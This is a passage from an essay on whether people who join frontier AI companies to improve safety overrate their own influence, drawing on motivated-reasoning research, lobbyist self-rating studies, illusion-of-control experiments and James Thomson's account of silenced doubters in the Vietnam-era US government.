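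In a later caffeine study by Sherman and Kunda, people who disliked a finding rated the research methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still recognised which parts of the research were stronger or weaker. An applicant to a frontier AI company may similarly see that some objections are good and still give them too little weight.

Wishes are often hard to tell from beliefs because, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) stress in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, what people want to be true is frequently what they already think is true. A researcher may believe that a job will do good because they want it, or want it because they believe it will do good, and in either case they would rate the arguments for joining highly. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the effects of wishes and beliefs. Participants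 stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study, with or without knowing its results. Both wishes and earlier beliefs biased their judgements.

The bias seems to be greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, and more limited when events will test the belief. There is little point in believing that you are a great athlete if the next race will prove you wrong. Insiders' evidence about their own influence is very ambiguous, and few events at work test it as clearly as a race would. Intelligence may not help much. Some studies find less bias among people who reason well about science, while others find that such people use their ability to defend what they already think. This research gives good reason to expect that a job offer from a frontier AI company distorts someone's judgement to some degree, but none of it measured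 how much.

### How much evidence is left?

Bayes' rule shows how much a given amount of bias would matter. It calculates the probability of a claim given some evidence, using how probable the claim was beforehand (the prior) and how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that joining is the best thing a particular person could do, and the evidence is that they concluded it was.

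As an invented example, suppose joining is best for 400 of 1,000 applicants, a prior of 40%. If 90% of those 400 judge correctly, 360 conclude that they should join. If 20% of the other 600 judge wrongly, another 120 conclude the same. Of the 480 people who conclude that they should join, 360, or 75%, are right.

Now suppose the attraction of the job raises the error rate among those 600 from 20% to 60%. Then 360 people wrongly conclude "join", as many as correctly do, and the chance that any one of them is right falls to 50%. If f is the error rate, the calculation is:

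**chance that joining is best = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × f)**

| How often people conclude "join" when it is wrong (f) | Chance that joining is best, given that they conclude "join" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% |

In the last row, people conclude "join" equally often whether joining is right or wrong. With bias this strong, their conclusion isn't evidence for or against joining, so the probability that joining is right is back at the prior of 40%. It would fall below 40% only if people concluded "join" more often when joining was wrong than when it was right. That could happen if the most harmful companies also offered the most tempting jobs, but a critic would have to argue for this separately.

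The prior also makes a big difference. Someone who thinks joining is best for only 5% of applicants would put the chance at 19% for an unbiased applicant who concludes "join", and at 7% for a biased one. People whose priors differ this much will still disagree even if they agree about the bias.

A refusal can be more informative than an acceptance. Someone who badly wants a job is less likely to turn it down by mistake, so suppose bias also raises the acceptance rate among people who should join from 90% to 98%. Only eight of those 400 people would then decline, along with 240 of the 600 who shouldn't join. If someone declines, the chance that joining would have been best is about 3%, compared with about 8% without the bias.

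Nobody knows the real error rates. Gregory Lewis suggested looking at groups, for instance to see whether people already committed to the opera are much more likely to decide that it is best for human welfare. But insiders may also know more. He thought the order of events could help separate knowledge from bias, as could checking whether insiders predict related matters better than outsiders do. For AI companies, a researcher could record what people think about joining before they have an offer, and ask them again a year after they start. Even then, a change of mind would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views wouldn't move towards those of his new colleagues, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

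### Is it a fallacy to bring up motives?

Insiders can object that someone's motive for making an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a mathematician's proof can be valid even if she wrote it to impress a rival.

A self-serving motive doesn't weaken the case for joining when other people can check the premises. If an Anthropic employee argues that the company's responsible scaling policy led competitors to adopt similar ones, outsiders can compare the dates and documents and ask the people who wrote the later policies, and then they have no need to consider the employee's salary.

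A self-serving motive weakens the case for joining when the key premise is a private estimate. If an applicant says they have a 5% chance of changing a decision, other people mostly have to take their word for it, and the applicant's motives affect how far to trust them. Readers of Carlsmith's essay can assess his reasons for thinking that Claude's guiding document matters, but not his comparison with the other work he might have done, because he kept the details private. He may well have got the comparison right, but readers can only judge it by how reliable people in his position usually are.

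Checkable premises can also mislead if a biased person chooses which to present. Gregory Lewis gave the example of a Christian apologist who argues that the evidence favours God's existence. Each argument may be sound, but the listener should still expect the selection to be slanted.

There are practical reasons to be sparing with accusations of bias. Scott Alexander observed in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that anyone can think of a bias for either side of almost any dispute, and that people tend to notice only those that affect their opponents. The person with the most at stake may also be the best informed. He thought it fair to point out a bias if doing so tells the listener something new, if someone can measure the bias, or if a less biased source is available.

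By these standards, telling a researcher that a job at OpenAI is prestigious achieves little, since they already know that. Revealing that someone who publicly recommends such jobs owns undisclosed shares in the company would achieve more. A less biased source is hard to find, because many of the people who know these companies best have worked for them. Alexander thought it was most valuable to look for one's own biases, since people know more about themselves and are less likely to invent accusations. He also made an exception for friends who trust each other.

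### Elmore and Cotton-Barratt on corruption

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told people who had joined frontier AI companies in the hope of influencing them that they were deluded and should quit. She argued that one new recruit could not change a company of 1,000 people with duties to its investors, and that the company would change the recruit instead. She also claimed that nobody would have chosen this route unless they had already been gradually worn down.

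That last claim is a debunking argument, and it is very hard to answer because an insider's defense of their choice can look like evidence of how worn down they are.

Elmore's other claims don't depend on anyone's motives. In 2016 she thought it was worth trying to get safety researchers into OpenAI, while the company was small and they might still shape its culture. She thinks ChatGPT's success ended that chance, and that the next two years proved OpenAI's safety teams expendable. When a commenter asked whether less careful people would take over if everyone in effective altruism left AI companies, she expected almost nothing to change at the companies. In the formula's terms, she thinks p_self and p_other are both close to zero, so even a small harm would make joining a mistake. The harm she stressed was that people who work at a company, hope to work there or have friends there may hold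 back from warning the public.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher also involved in effective altruism, replied that the advice was at least overstated, and probably harmful if people took it literally. His impression of insiders was not that they inevitably become corrupt, and he asked Elmore why she believed this. He thought it useful for insiders to consider whether they might be a villain's henchmen, because they might then notice things they had overlooked, but he didn't accept that this was what they really were.

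He agreed that some people might keep quiet, but suspected that those who want jobs in AI policy feel this pressure more than those who deal with the companies. Working at a company can also give someone expertise and a bigger audience. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less effect on public debate if it had come from an unaffiliated group.

Neither Elmore nor Cotton-Barratt offered much evidence about how often insiders become corrupt. Elmore acknowledged leaving out a lot of evidence, and Cotton-Barratt relied on his impressions. But even if Elmore were right that every insider's judgement is worthless, that would only be a reason to disregard insiders' opinions and return to the view one held before hearing them. To show that insiders should quit, she needs her separate claim that nobody can influence these companies from within. That claim is the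 important part of her post, and people can debate it without discussing anyone's character.

### Must power have changed the person?

The argument resumed in May 2026 in the comments on Rowe's essay. To calebp's point that corrupted people would still come across as thoughtful, Ben West replied that this felt like "privileging the hypothesis", or singling out one explanation for special attention before the evidence favours it. (calebp had been careful not to claim that anyone actually was corrupt.)

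West thought the cases people usually cite had other explanations. The founders of Mechanize, a company many in effective altruism object to, seemed to him to have unusual moral and factual beliefs rather than to have given in to money. Another commenter gave the example of people who had gone through safety programmes such as MATS and now worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. West knew only a handful of them, but didn't think the work had corrupted them either. One person had told him that a safety fellowship mainly taught them that they didn't share the other participants' worry about human extinction.

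However, a debunking argument doesn't require power to have changed anybody. Someone who has dreamed since childhood of working on the most advanced AI might decide to join whether or not they would be useful. Their decision is then weak evidence of their usefulness, even though they haven't changed. If West is right about the people he knows, that is a good defence of their integrity, but it doesn't show that anyone should rely on their estimates of how much good they do. It matters whether a wish or a belief inclined them towards the work, because other people can examine the grounds for a belief.

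Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, suggested in the same discussion that people should keep debating the arguments but give somewhat less weight to the opinions of those who stand to gain money or power. That seems about right. In the invented example, "somewhat less weight" meant going from 75% to 50%.

### Do outsiders have self-serving motives too?

People who stay outside also benefit from their choice. They can keep a clear conscience, their friends may admire them for turning down the money, and nobody will blame them if the company causes a disaster. Some would conclude that they should stay out whether or not that was true.

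People who refuse to do something distasteful, even for the sake of a good result, face a similar charge. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, the philosopher Bernard Williams examined the suspicion that they care more about their own virtue than about other people. He had earlier imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but has the chance of a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. This is the simplest form of the argument from replaceability. George might refuse because he can't bring himself to help make such weapons, or because he likes to think of himself as someone who wouldn't. Only the second reason is self-indulgent, but other people may be unable to tell which one moved him.

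Friends can bias a person for or against joining. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have at times been "overly purist" about safety work that might also speed up AI, although he sees arguments on both sides. An Anthropic employee who commented on his essay thought that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than owning shares does, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily matters ten times as much. The employee owns Anthropic shares, and so has a self-interested reason to think that shares matter little. But if the point about surroundings is right, it also applies to an outsider whose friends all despise the companies. Some outsiders also have professional interests. A campaigner, for example, may have built a career on the claim that nobody can reform these companies from within.

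The earlier calculation also works for outsiders. If joining is best for 40% of applicants, staying out is best for the other 60%. Suppose people conclude "stay out" 90% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who concludes this has an 87% chance of being right. If the wish to keep their hands clean raises the 20% to 60%, that chance falls to 69%. The drop is smaller than it was for insiders only because the invented 40% figure favours staying out.

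It is reasonable to expect a stronger bias among insiders than outsiders, because a frontier AI company can offer money as well as admiration, while outsiders often take a pay cut. Nobody has measured either bias. Outsiders, like insiders, rely on their own estimates of their influence. Someone who turns down a job because they think they would have no influence there will never find out whether they were right, and a campaigner's belief that their protests will change a company's behaviour can be as hard to check as an employee's belief that their memos will.

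## Do people close to power overrate their influence?

Nobody has compared what staff at frontier AI companies believe they changed with what they did change. The closest evidence comes from lobbyists, who also work near powerful people and often can't tell whether a decision would have gone the same way without them. Many lobbyists report success on proposals where the decision went against them, and the best-paid and best-connected are the most likely to rate themselves highly. The evidence that power itself makes people overrate their influence is much weaker. But people who ask someone directly for a favour tend to underrate their chances of getting it.

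A person's felt influence is how much influence they believe they have. In the formula for net value, it is the applicant's own guess at p_self.

### What lobbyists claimed and what happened

Lyons, McKay and Reifler (2019), in *High-status lobbyists are most likely to overrate their success*, reanalysed interviews with 776 lobbyists in the United States. The interviews came from the research for *The Hollow Core*, a 1993 book by the sociologist John Heinz and three colleagues. Interviewers gave each lobbyist a list of prominent policy proposals in agriculture, health, energy or labour, 77 in all. The lobbyist picked up to five that they had worked on closely and said whether their client or organisation was for or against each one. Interviewers then asked whether the client or organisation had achieved all, most, about half, few or none of its objectives.

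Lyons and colleagues then looked up what had happened to each proposal. They used an annual record of the work of Congress, and turned to newspapers and scholarly papers for proposals too minor to appear there. They kept strictly to the wording on the interviewers' list and checked whether the proposal, in that form, had become law by the time of the interviews. A lobbyist who had supported a successful proposal, or opposed an unsuccessful one, counted as having got the preferred outcome. In nearly a quarter of cases the lobbyist wouldn't say clearly which side they were on, so there was no way to score the result. The other cases came out like this:

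| Objectives the lobbyist said they achieved | Preferred outcome happened | Preferred outcome did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 16% |
| Most | 33% | 16% |
| About half | 14% | 16% |
| Few | 10% | 24% |
| None | 7% | 28% |

Lobbyists' answers clearly reflected actual outcomes in part, since those who got their preferred outcome were about twice as likely as those who did not to say they had achieved most or all of their objectives. But 32% of those who did not get it still said they had achieved most or all. The opposite mistake, if it was one, was rarer, with only 17% of those who got their preferred outcome saying they had achieved few or none.

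Some of that 32% may have been right. A lobbyist can fail to stop a bill and still get its worst clause removed, and a simple record of whether the bill passed would miss this. So the researchers also compared each lobbyist's rating of their own success with the average rating given by everyone on the same side of the proposal. Suppose five lobbyists opposed a bill that passed, and on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all) they rated their success 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. The average is 2.4, so the last lobbyist is 2.6 points above it. Since all five faced the same result, the fifth either got something the others didn't or overrated their own success.

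This comparison can show which lobbyists rate themselves higher than their allies do, but not whether lobbyists as a group overrate themselves, because differences from an average always cancel out. If all five had exaggerated equally, nobody would stand out. The table above is better evidence for the claim about the whole group.

### Which lobbyists rated themselves highest?

Both methods identified the same kinds of people. The figures below show the change in a lobbyist's chance of claiming to have achieved most or all of their objectives, with all other variables held at their averages.

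| Difference between lobbyists | Change in chance of claiming most or all |
|---|---|
| Got the preferred outcome, rather than not | +36 points |
| Income near the very top, rather than a third of the way down | +15 points |
| Handles a wide range of issues, rather than one | +8 points |
| Lives in the Washington area | +5 points |
| Has worked in Congress | +5 points |
| Works for a public interest group | −11 points |

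Lobbyists also claimed more success if they had spotted the issue for their client themselves, or if they had contacted a federal agency, usually as well as Congress. Lyons and colleagues had expected this, because people who remember a lot of their own effort tend to give it more credit for the result.

Higher income and experience in Congress went with higher self-ratings but did not predict real outcomes. This is evidence against the objection that well-paid, well-connected lobbyists rate themselves higher because they are better at the job. Lobbyists who lived near Washington also rated themselves higher, but they got their preferred outcome slightly less often than the rest. Public interest lobbyists rated themselves lower but lost less often than others. Contacting an agency was the only thing that went with both higher self-ratings and better results.

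The low ratings from public interest lobbyists could have two explanations. Their organisations often present themselves as outsiders fighting powerful opponents, and the staff may come to see themselves as underdogs who rarely win. Or they may want more than industry lobbyists do. An industry lobbyist might want Congress to let each inspector check more chickens per hour, and can get all of that in one vote. Someone who wants to end hunger could win a similar vote and still truthfully say they had achieved few of their objectives. In that case their low ratings are accurate.

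It is also unclear whether status makes people overrate themselves. In earlier experiments, the psychologist Cameron Anderson and others found that overconfident people gain status in groups because they seem competent, whether or not they are. So the lobbyists with the best jobs may have got them partly by overrating themselves. Either way, outsiders who meet senior people will probably hear some inflated accounts of their influence.

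The study has serious limits. The interviews are well over thirty years old and cover only American federal policy, and 87% of the lobbyists were men. Income, location and the other traits and activities together explain only about 3% of the variation in how people rated themselves relative to their allies, so knowing that a lobbyist is rich and lives in Washington barely helps predict whether that lobbyist exaggerates.

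The question about success also covered only the client or organisation, not the lobbyist's contribution. A lobbyist who made no difference could still correctly report that their client got everything it wanted. So the study measures whether people overrate their side's success, but people can also overrate their influence by taking credit for a real success that would have happened anyway, which the study doesn't measure.

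But the lobbyists were talking to academics who had promised them anonymity, so they had less reason to boast than they would with a client. Many probably believed what they said.

### Other ways to measure influence

Political scientists measure influence in three main ways. They ask people about their own influence, ask those people's peers, or compare the final policy with what those people wanted, which is called preference attainment. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, tried all three on the same organisations, combining a survey of 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy with documents from official consultations.

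Each measure has a weakness. People know about their own private conversations, but they may exaggerate their influence, or play it down to avoid a backlash. Peers can correct one person's bias, but they mostly notice visible activity such as advertising campaigns. Preference attainment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it gives the highest score to an organisation that did nothing and got lucky, and no credit to one that lost but prevented a worse outcome.

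In Switzerland, organisations' ratings of their own influence partly overlapped with their reputation among peers, but preference attainment, meaning how closely final policies matched their wishes, seemed to measure something else. Organisations that spent more on politics rated themselves as more influential, and their peers agreed, but their preference attainment was lower.

Perhaps spending money makes organisations look more influential than they are to everyone, including themselves. Or perhaps organisations spend more when they expect to lose or are asking for more, in which case the money may have helped even though the result disappointed them. Oeri and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does mean that insiders shouldn't be too reassured when colleagues call them influential, since those colleagues may be reacting to the same meetings and memos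 that impressed the insiders.

Among the American lobbyists, the average rating on one side of a proposal followed the real outcome much more closely (a correlation of 0.63) than individual ratings did (0.37). Some improvement was to be expected even if nobody was biased, because averaging cancels out individual errors. More importantly, this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Swiss one, because the lobbyists described how well their own organisations had done, whereas the Swiss peers judged how influential somebody else was. It is probably more useful to ask several colleagues what happened to a proposal than who influenced it.

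Not every survey finds much self-flattery. In *It's All Relative* (Newmark and Nownes, 2014), 181 lobbyists in five American states gave their own organisation an average influence rating of 5.86 on an index from 0 to 9, compared with 5.6 for organisations with similar goals and 5.56 for their opponents. Individual answers varied so much that gaps this small could be due to chance. The survey didn't measure real outcomes, so it can't show whether everyone's ratings were too high.

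*Structural lobbying power* (2026) is relevant to the other kind of mistake, taking credit for something that would have happened anyway. It surveyed interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, including leaders of groups that hardly lobbied. Leaders of larger organisations said they got more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. On Covid policy, business groups and economically important sectors also did better. The study's explanation is that governments automatically favour some economically important interests. The leaders were describing their own success, so some of the difference could be exaggeration by people who run large organisations. But if the explanation is even partly right, a lobbyist for a large company will see many wins that they did not cause.

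People inside an AI company can overrate their influence in the same way. Suppose a safety researcher argues for delaying ten releases, and the company delays six. It would have delayed five of those anyway because the product was unreliable or the lawyers were nervous. To the researcher, this looks like a 60% success rate, but they changed only one decision in ten. To notice the mistake, someone would have to find out why the company delayed each release, not just which ones it delayed.

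### Does power create an illusion of control?

The lobbyist studies can only compare people who already differ in status. To test whether power itself changes people's beliefs, psychologists have randomly given some participants power, or the feeling of it.

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Illusory Control* by Fast, Gruenfeld, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009). Its three main experiments had 38, 30 and 79 participants. In the first, some people wrote about a time when they had power over someone else, while others wrote about a time when someone had power over them, or about something neutral. They could then win a prize on the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Everyone who had written about having power chose to roll, compared with fewer than 70% of the others. In the other two, people who felt powerful reported more control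 over outcomes they could not influence. They were also more optimistic, thought better of themselves and were more inclined to act.

The thirty-eight people were in three groups of about a dozen each, so a few different choices would have changed the result a lot.

Choosing to roll a die is also a weak sign of an illusion of control. Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016), in *Let me take the wheel*, call this kind of measure "soft". People may roll because it is more fun than watching, or because they think the experimenter expects it. Rolling is free and doesn't reduce their chance of winning, so someone who knows that dice are random could still choose it. A better test is whether people will give something up to roll. In an earlier study by Grou and Tabak, 67% of participants rolled the die themselves when it was free, but only 12% did when they had to pay.

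Tobias-Webb and colleagues built a game around this idea for 78 students at Cambridge. In each round the computer dealt 13 cards face down in a circle, with one part of the circle marked as a win zone and another as a loss zone. A student won £1 if the ace lay in the win zone and lost £1 if it lay in the loss zone. In some rounds the zones were fixed. In others the student could rotate them, free or for 10 pence. Since nobody could see the cards, rotating the zones didn't help, so paying to do it only reduced the student's final bonus.

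Students were more confident of winning when they had turned the zones themselves. They were more likely to turn them when they felt confident, especially if they had to pay to do it. Those who paid more frequently tended to rate their control higher in a separate task. So some people seem to believe they have control when they don't, strongly enough to spend a little money on it. But nobody in this experiment had power over anyone else, so it doesn't show that power strengthens the belief.

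A much larger set of experiments casts doubt on a related effect, that people feel more likely to win a lottery when they choose their own ticket. Psychologists had long believed this, but Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, found almost no evidence for it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one lottery, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9, and people given random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50.

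In the few cases where choosers did feel luckier, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing had not caused the feeling. Suppose a few people wrongly believe that the middle of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they all take that ticket and feel confident, but if the experimenter hands out tickets at random, most of them get a different one and don't feel confident. The choosers are more confident on average, but only because choosing let them act on a belief they already had.

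This is about choice, not power, so it doesn't contradict Fast and colleagues. But anyone who compares insiders with outsiders could make the same mistake. Suppose a survey found that OpenAI employees believe one person can change the company's decisions, while people who turned down jobs there believe the opposite. Working at OpenAI may have inflated the employees' sense of their influence, or people who already believed this may have been more likely to take the jobs. A single survey of the two groups couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

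### Have other researchers reproduced the effects of power?

Fast and colleagues' first experiment depended on asking people to remember a time when they had power. This became the most popular way to study power in the laboratory, but researchers have since found several problems with it.

One problem is that someone who has just written a paragraph about having power can easily guess that the study is about power, and then behave as they think a powerful person should, as Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) point out in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*. They tested this online with 1,632 people. Some participants did the usual writing task. Others got a small amount of real power, the right to divide lottery tickets freely among five people, and nobody mentioned the word "power". At the end, the researchers offered participants a small bonus for identifying what the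 study was about. In the writing version, 39% correctly guessed that power was supposed to increase risk-taking, compared with 20% in the version with real power. More people also guessed correctly when the researchers asked how powerful they felt before measuring the result. With both the writing task and this question, 46% guessed correctly, compared with 7% with neither.

Khademi and colleagues found that power made people describe themselves as about 4% more willing to take risks, but had no detectable effect on either of two tasks in which risky choices could win or lose them money. They were studying risk, not control, so this isn't a failed replication of *Illusory Control*. But Fast and colleagues relied on measures similar to the self-descriptions, in which people could give the expected answer without losing anything.

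Another problem is that participants are tired of being asked to recall experiences of power. In *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, Rinderknecht (2019) studied workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many psychologists recruit participants. The workers widely disliked these recall tasks, and 41% reported seeing them at least once a week. Rinderknecht also tested an idea from Fast and colleagues using a somewhat different procedure (a conceptual replication). Recalling a time of power didn't improve people's mood as expected, and it failed to reproduce the original findings. A different way of making people feel powerful, which they minded less, did reproduce them. These results give some support to Fast and colleagues' idea, but not to their recall method.

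Researchers who use the recall method have defended it. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) argued that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Mayiwar and Lai repeated a different experiment on power and found that powerful participants were no readier to act than a control group. The original team replied in *Social and Personal Power* that a change in the instructions explained this, and that the results otherwise largely supported them. Either defence may be correct. But if the effect disappears whenever the instructions change or a memory comes slowly, it probably has little force in an office, where people have many other things on their minds.

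Experiments on power can also leave it unclear which group has the distorted view. Many compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, and Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2016) noted in *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* that researchers tend to attribute any difference to having power, though it might equally come from lacking it. Schaerer and colleagues concluded that comparing powerful people only with a neutral group exaggerates the effect of power. If executives at AI companies have a fair idea of their influence and junior staff feel more helpless than they are, it is the junior staff who should revise their estimates upwards.

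The laboratory evidence that power makes people overrate their control is thin, and it does not show that an Anthropic employee will overrate theirs.

### People underrate their power to ask

One line of research has found that people have more influence than they think. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (2008), Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (now Vanessa Bohns) had participants guess how many strangers they would have to approach to get a favour, then go out and ask. Participants expected to approach about 20 people to get five questionnaires filled in, but needed to approach only about 10. Bohns and colleagues have since found the same pattern with many other requests. They think this happens because people asking for something consider the trouble it will cause, but forget how awkward it is to refuse someone to their face.

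The finding is relevant to insiders because much of their work is asking for things. A researcher may need a colleague to read a draft, lend some computing power or add an item to a meeting's agenda. If Bohns is right, many will ask too rarely because they expect a refusal. Access also helps because insiders can stop the head of a product team in the corridor and ask in person, which an outsider can't do. They lose this advantage if they write instead. In *Ask in person* (2017), Roghanizad and Bohns found that people who made requests of strangers by email overestimated how many would agree.

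But getting one person to do a small favour is very different from changing what an organisation decides. The favour takes the stranger in the experiment a few minutes, while delaying a release may cost a company a great deal of money. The stranger also decides on the spot while the asker waits. A company usually decides later, after other people have made their own requests, and often without the person who raised the concern in the room, so nobody has to feel awkward about saying no. An executive can also agree politely in conversation and then do nothing.

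Large decisions also usually need several people to agree. Suppose four executives must all approve a delay, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four agree is only 24%. A researcher who wins over the first executive and expects the company to respond the same way will be far too optimistic. A researcher who considers all four but underrates the chance of persuading each, as people in Bohns's studies did, might put each chance at 50% and the combined chance at about 6%, which is too low. So the same person can underrate their influence over individuals and overrate their influence over the company.

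What officials do after meeting someone who wants something from them is a separate question, which political scientists have studied with field experiments.

### What carries over to AI safety staff?

AI safety staff at frontier companies resemble the lobbyists who overrated themselves. They are well paid, many live where their industry is concentrated, and their jobs are prestigious. Lyons and colleagues suggested that researchers look for the same bias in Silicon Valley.

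They also resemble the public interest lobbyists, who rated themselves lower than the rest. They took their jobs to protect other people, and many see themselves as a minority working against commercial pressure. Their goals are so large that a researcher who wants to prevent a global catastrophe could persuade the company to run a better safety test and still reasonably feel they had achieved very little.

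The American study gives a rough idea of how these influences might combine. In its fullest statistical model, the combined effect of living near Washington and having worked in Congress raised self-ratings about as much as working for a public interest group lowered them. High pay raised them further. So a well-paid public interest lobbyist with both of those advantages would probably rate their own influence higher than an ordinary industry lobbyist with neither. But the model assumes that each trait has the same effect whatever the person's other traits are, and very few public interest groups pay as well as a frontier AI company. Nobody knows whether a sense of mission still makes people rate their influence more modestly once they are rich.

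The finding most likely to carry over is that people's accounts of their own success are related to what happened but often too generous, and that those close to the centre deserve no extra trust for sounding sure. The risk of taking credit for decisions that would have gone the same way anyway should carry over too, since it comes from the insider's position and would affect even someone with no vanity. If anything, the risk should be greater at companies such as Anthropic, whose leaders already share many of their safety staff's concerns. The more often those leaders would have chosen caution without being asked, the more often safety researchers will see the company do what they recommended.

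We can't use these studies to calculate how much to discount an insider's estimate. In the earlier example of a job applicant, an error of 1.5 percentage points was enough to make joining harmful. The lobbyists were 5 or 15 points more likely to claim success, but that isn't directly comparable, because it measures how often people say their side won, while an applicant is estimating their chance of changing a future decision. Even a bias much smaller than the lobbyists' could matter, and studies like these would be too crude to detect it.

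## How does the wish to stay inside affect judgement?

An insider who wants to keep their influence has a reason not to use it. Objecting to a decision may annoy the people who grant access, so it often seems wiser to save the objection for a more important decision. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, wrote the best-known account of where this can lead. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked how able and well-meaning officials had taken their country into a disastrous war, and what had happened to the doubters among them.

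The government had few real experts on Vietnam, and it listened to them less as the war became more sensitive. Harassed senior generalists took over, and energetic "can-do guys" replaced pessimistic specialists. But some doubters stayed, including very senior ones. Thomson thought they failed partly because they held back objections, and partly because their colleagues grew comfortable with the objections they did make.

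### The effectiveness trap

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset was "effectiveness", a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing colleagues could whisper about someone was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." Officials therefore chose their fights carefully, and they were strongly inclined to give way on the current issue so that people would listen to them on later ones. He called this the effectiveness trap. It works roughly like this:

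1. An official disagrees with a decision, but expects to lose the argument and some standing with it.
2. They say nothing, to save that standing for a decision that matters more.
3. The next decision comes up. They would probably still lose, and there are still later decisions to save for, so they keep quiet again.
4. Speaking up gets harder. The official now has more standing to lose, and would have to explain why they accepted the earlier steps.
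5. They leave the job, or the policy becomes irreversible, and they have never used the influence they saved.

The reasoning in the third step would fail only at the last important decision, and officials rarely know which one that is. Thomson thought the last good chance to get out of Vietnam came in the summer of 1964, when President Johnson asked his chief advisers for the widest possible range of options. They gave him one serious option, bombing North Vietnam, and two that nobody could choose (in effect, blowing up the world or running away). Thomson didn't say how many of those advisers had private doubts, so it is unclear how much the trap contributed to their unanimity.

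Thomson saw the same silence even in rich and famous men whose place in history was secure, so ambition doesn't fully explain it. These men couldn't bear to lose their connection with power. Hope also made it easier to wait. At a dinner in January 1965, Thomson took one of the highest officials aside and said he was worried about the plan to bomb. The official told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would soon take over in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave. After the bombing began, Thomson and others kept telling themselves there would be a peace conference within six months.

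Some doubters also proposed plans they thought their superiors might accept. In late 1964 and early 1965, State Department planners who wanted peace and opposed the bombing recommended sending ground troops instead, as something to bargain away later. Military men who dreaded a land war in Asia recommended bombing. By the end of 1965 the United States was doing both. Thomson presented this as a miscalculation rather than an example of the trap, but it shows the risk of opposing one harmful plan by proposing another.

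### The domestication of dissenters

Other doubters did speak up, and their colleagues made them feel welcome, which Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". His main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. When Ball began to express doubts about the war, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to make his case. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right. His colleagues were also pleased, since they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and they went on to escalate the war.

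Thomson admitted that it had worked on him too. His boss at the White House used to call Thomson his "favorite dove", which gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance. C. S. Lewis had warned that people get into an inner ring by going along with it, but Thomson's disagreement helped him belong to one, as long as he expressed it in a way the others could enjoy.

Domesticated doubters were also useful to the people they disagreed with. The White House used them to calm critics of the war, since they could talk to other doubters sympathetically. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson received delegations from a women's peace group, under orders to keep such visitors away from busy policy-makers. In September 1965 he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he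 fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

This work counts toward C in the formula for net value, as part of the harm a person does by taking the role. A doubter who reassures the public may help keep a policy in place, and a replacement who plainly supported it would be less convincing.

### How silence and a polite hearing come to count as influence

The wish to stay inside can distort an insider's estimate of their own usefulness. If they object and colleagues listen politely, they may count that as influence, and they may count keeping quiet as an investment in later influence. Either way, their estimate goes up even if no decision has changed.

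A safety researcher at an AI company might think they have a 10% chance of winning an argument with the leadership, and that each objection they hold back will raise their chance next time by 5 percentage points. Over two years, they might let five decisions pass without objecting.

| What the researcher lets pass | Chance they think they have next time | Decisions changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| A shortened safety test | 15% | 0 |
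| A vague public report on risks | 20% | 0 |
| A postponed security upgrade | 25% | 0 |
| A product launch before the review is finished | 30% | 0 |
| An early start on training a much larger model | 35% | 0 |

The researcher now feels three and a half times as influential as at the start, but has changed nothing. They don't know whether the 35% is right because they have never tested it. Managers may trust a colleague who rarely complains, but they may also learn that this colleague will put up with anything.

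Waiting is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the researcher is right about how their influence grows, and the fifth decision matters five times as much as each of the first four. If they object every time and their chance of success stays at 10%, the expected value is 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.9. If they keep quiet four times and then object with a 30% chance of success, the expected value is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

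But waiting helps only if the researcher speaks up at the fifth decision. If the chance of that is s, waiting is worth 1.5 × s, which is more than 0.9 only if s is above 60%. Someone who has kept quiet four times, for a reason that still applies the fifth time, shouldn't be too sure that they will speak up.

### Why do officials who disagree seldom resign?

Thomson thought that American officials had an extra reason to stay. In a parliamentary system, a minister who resigns can go on criticising the government from the back benches, but an American official who resigns has no such position to return to. This makes it easy for officials to argue that by staying they can at least prevent a few bad things.

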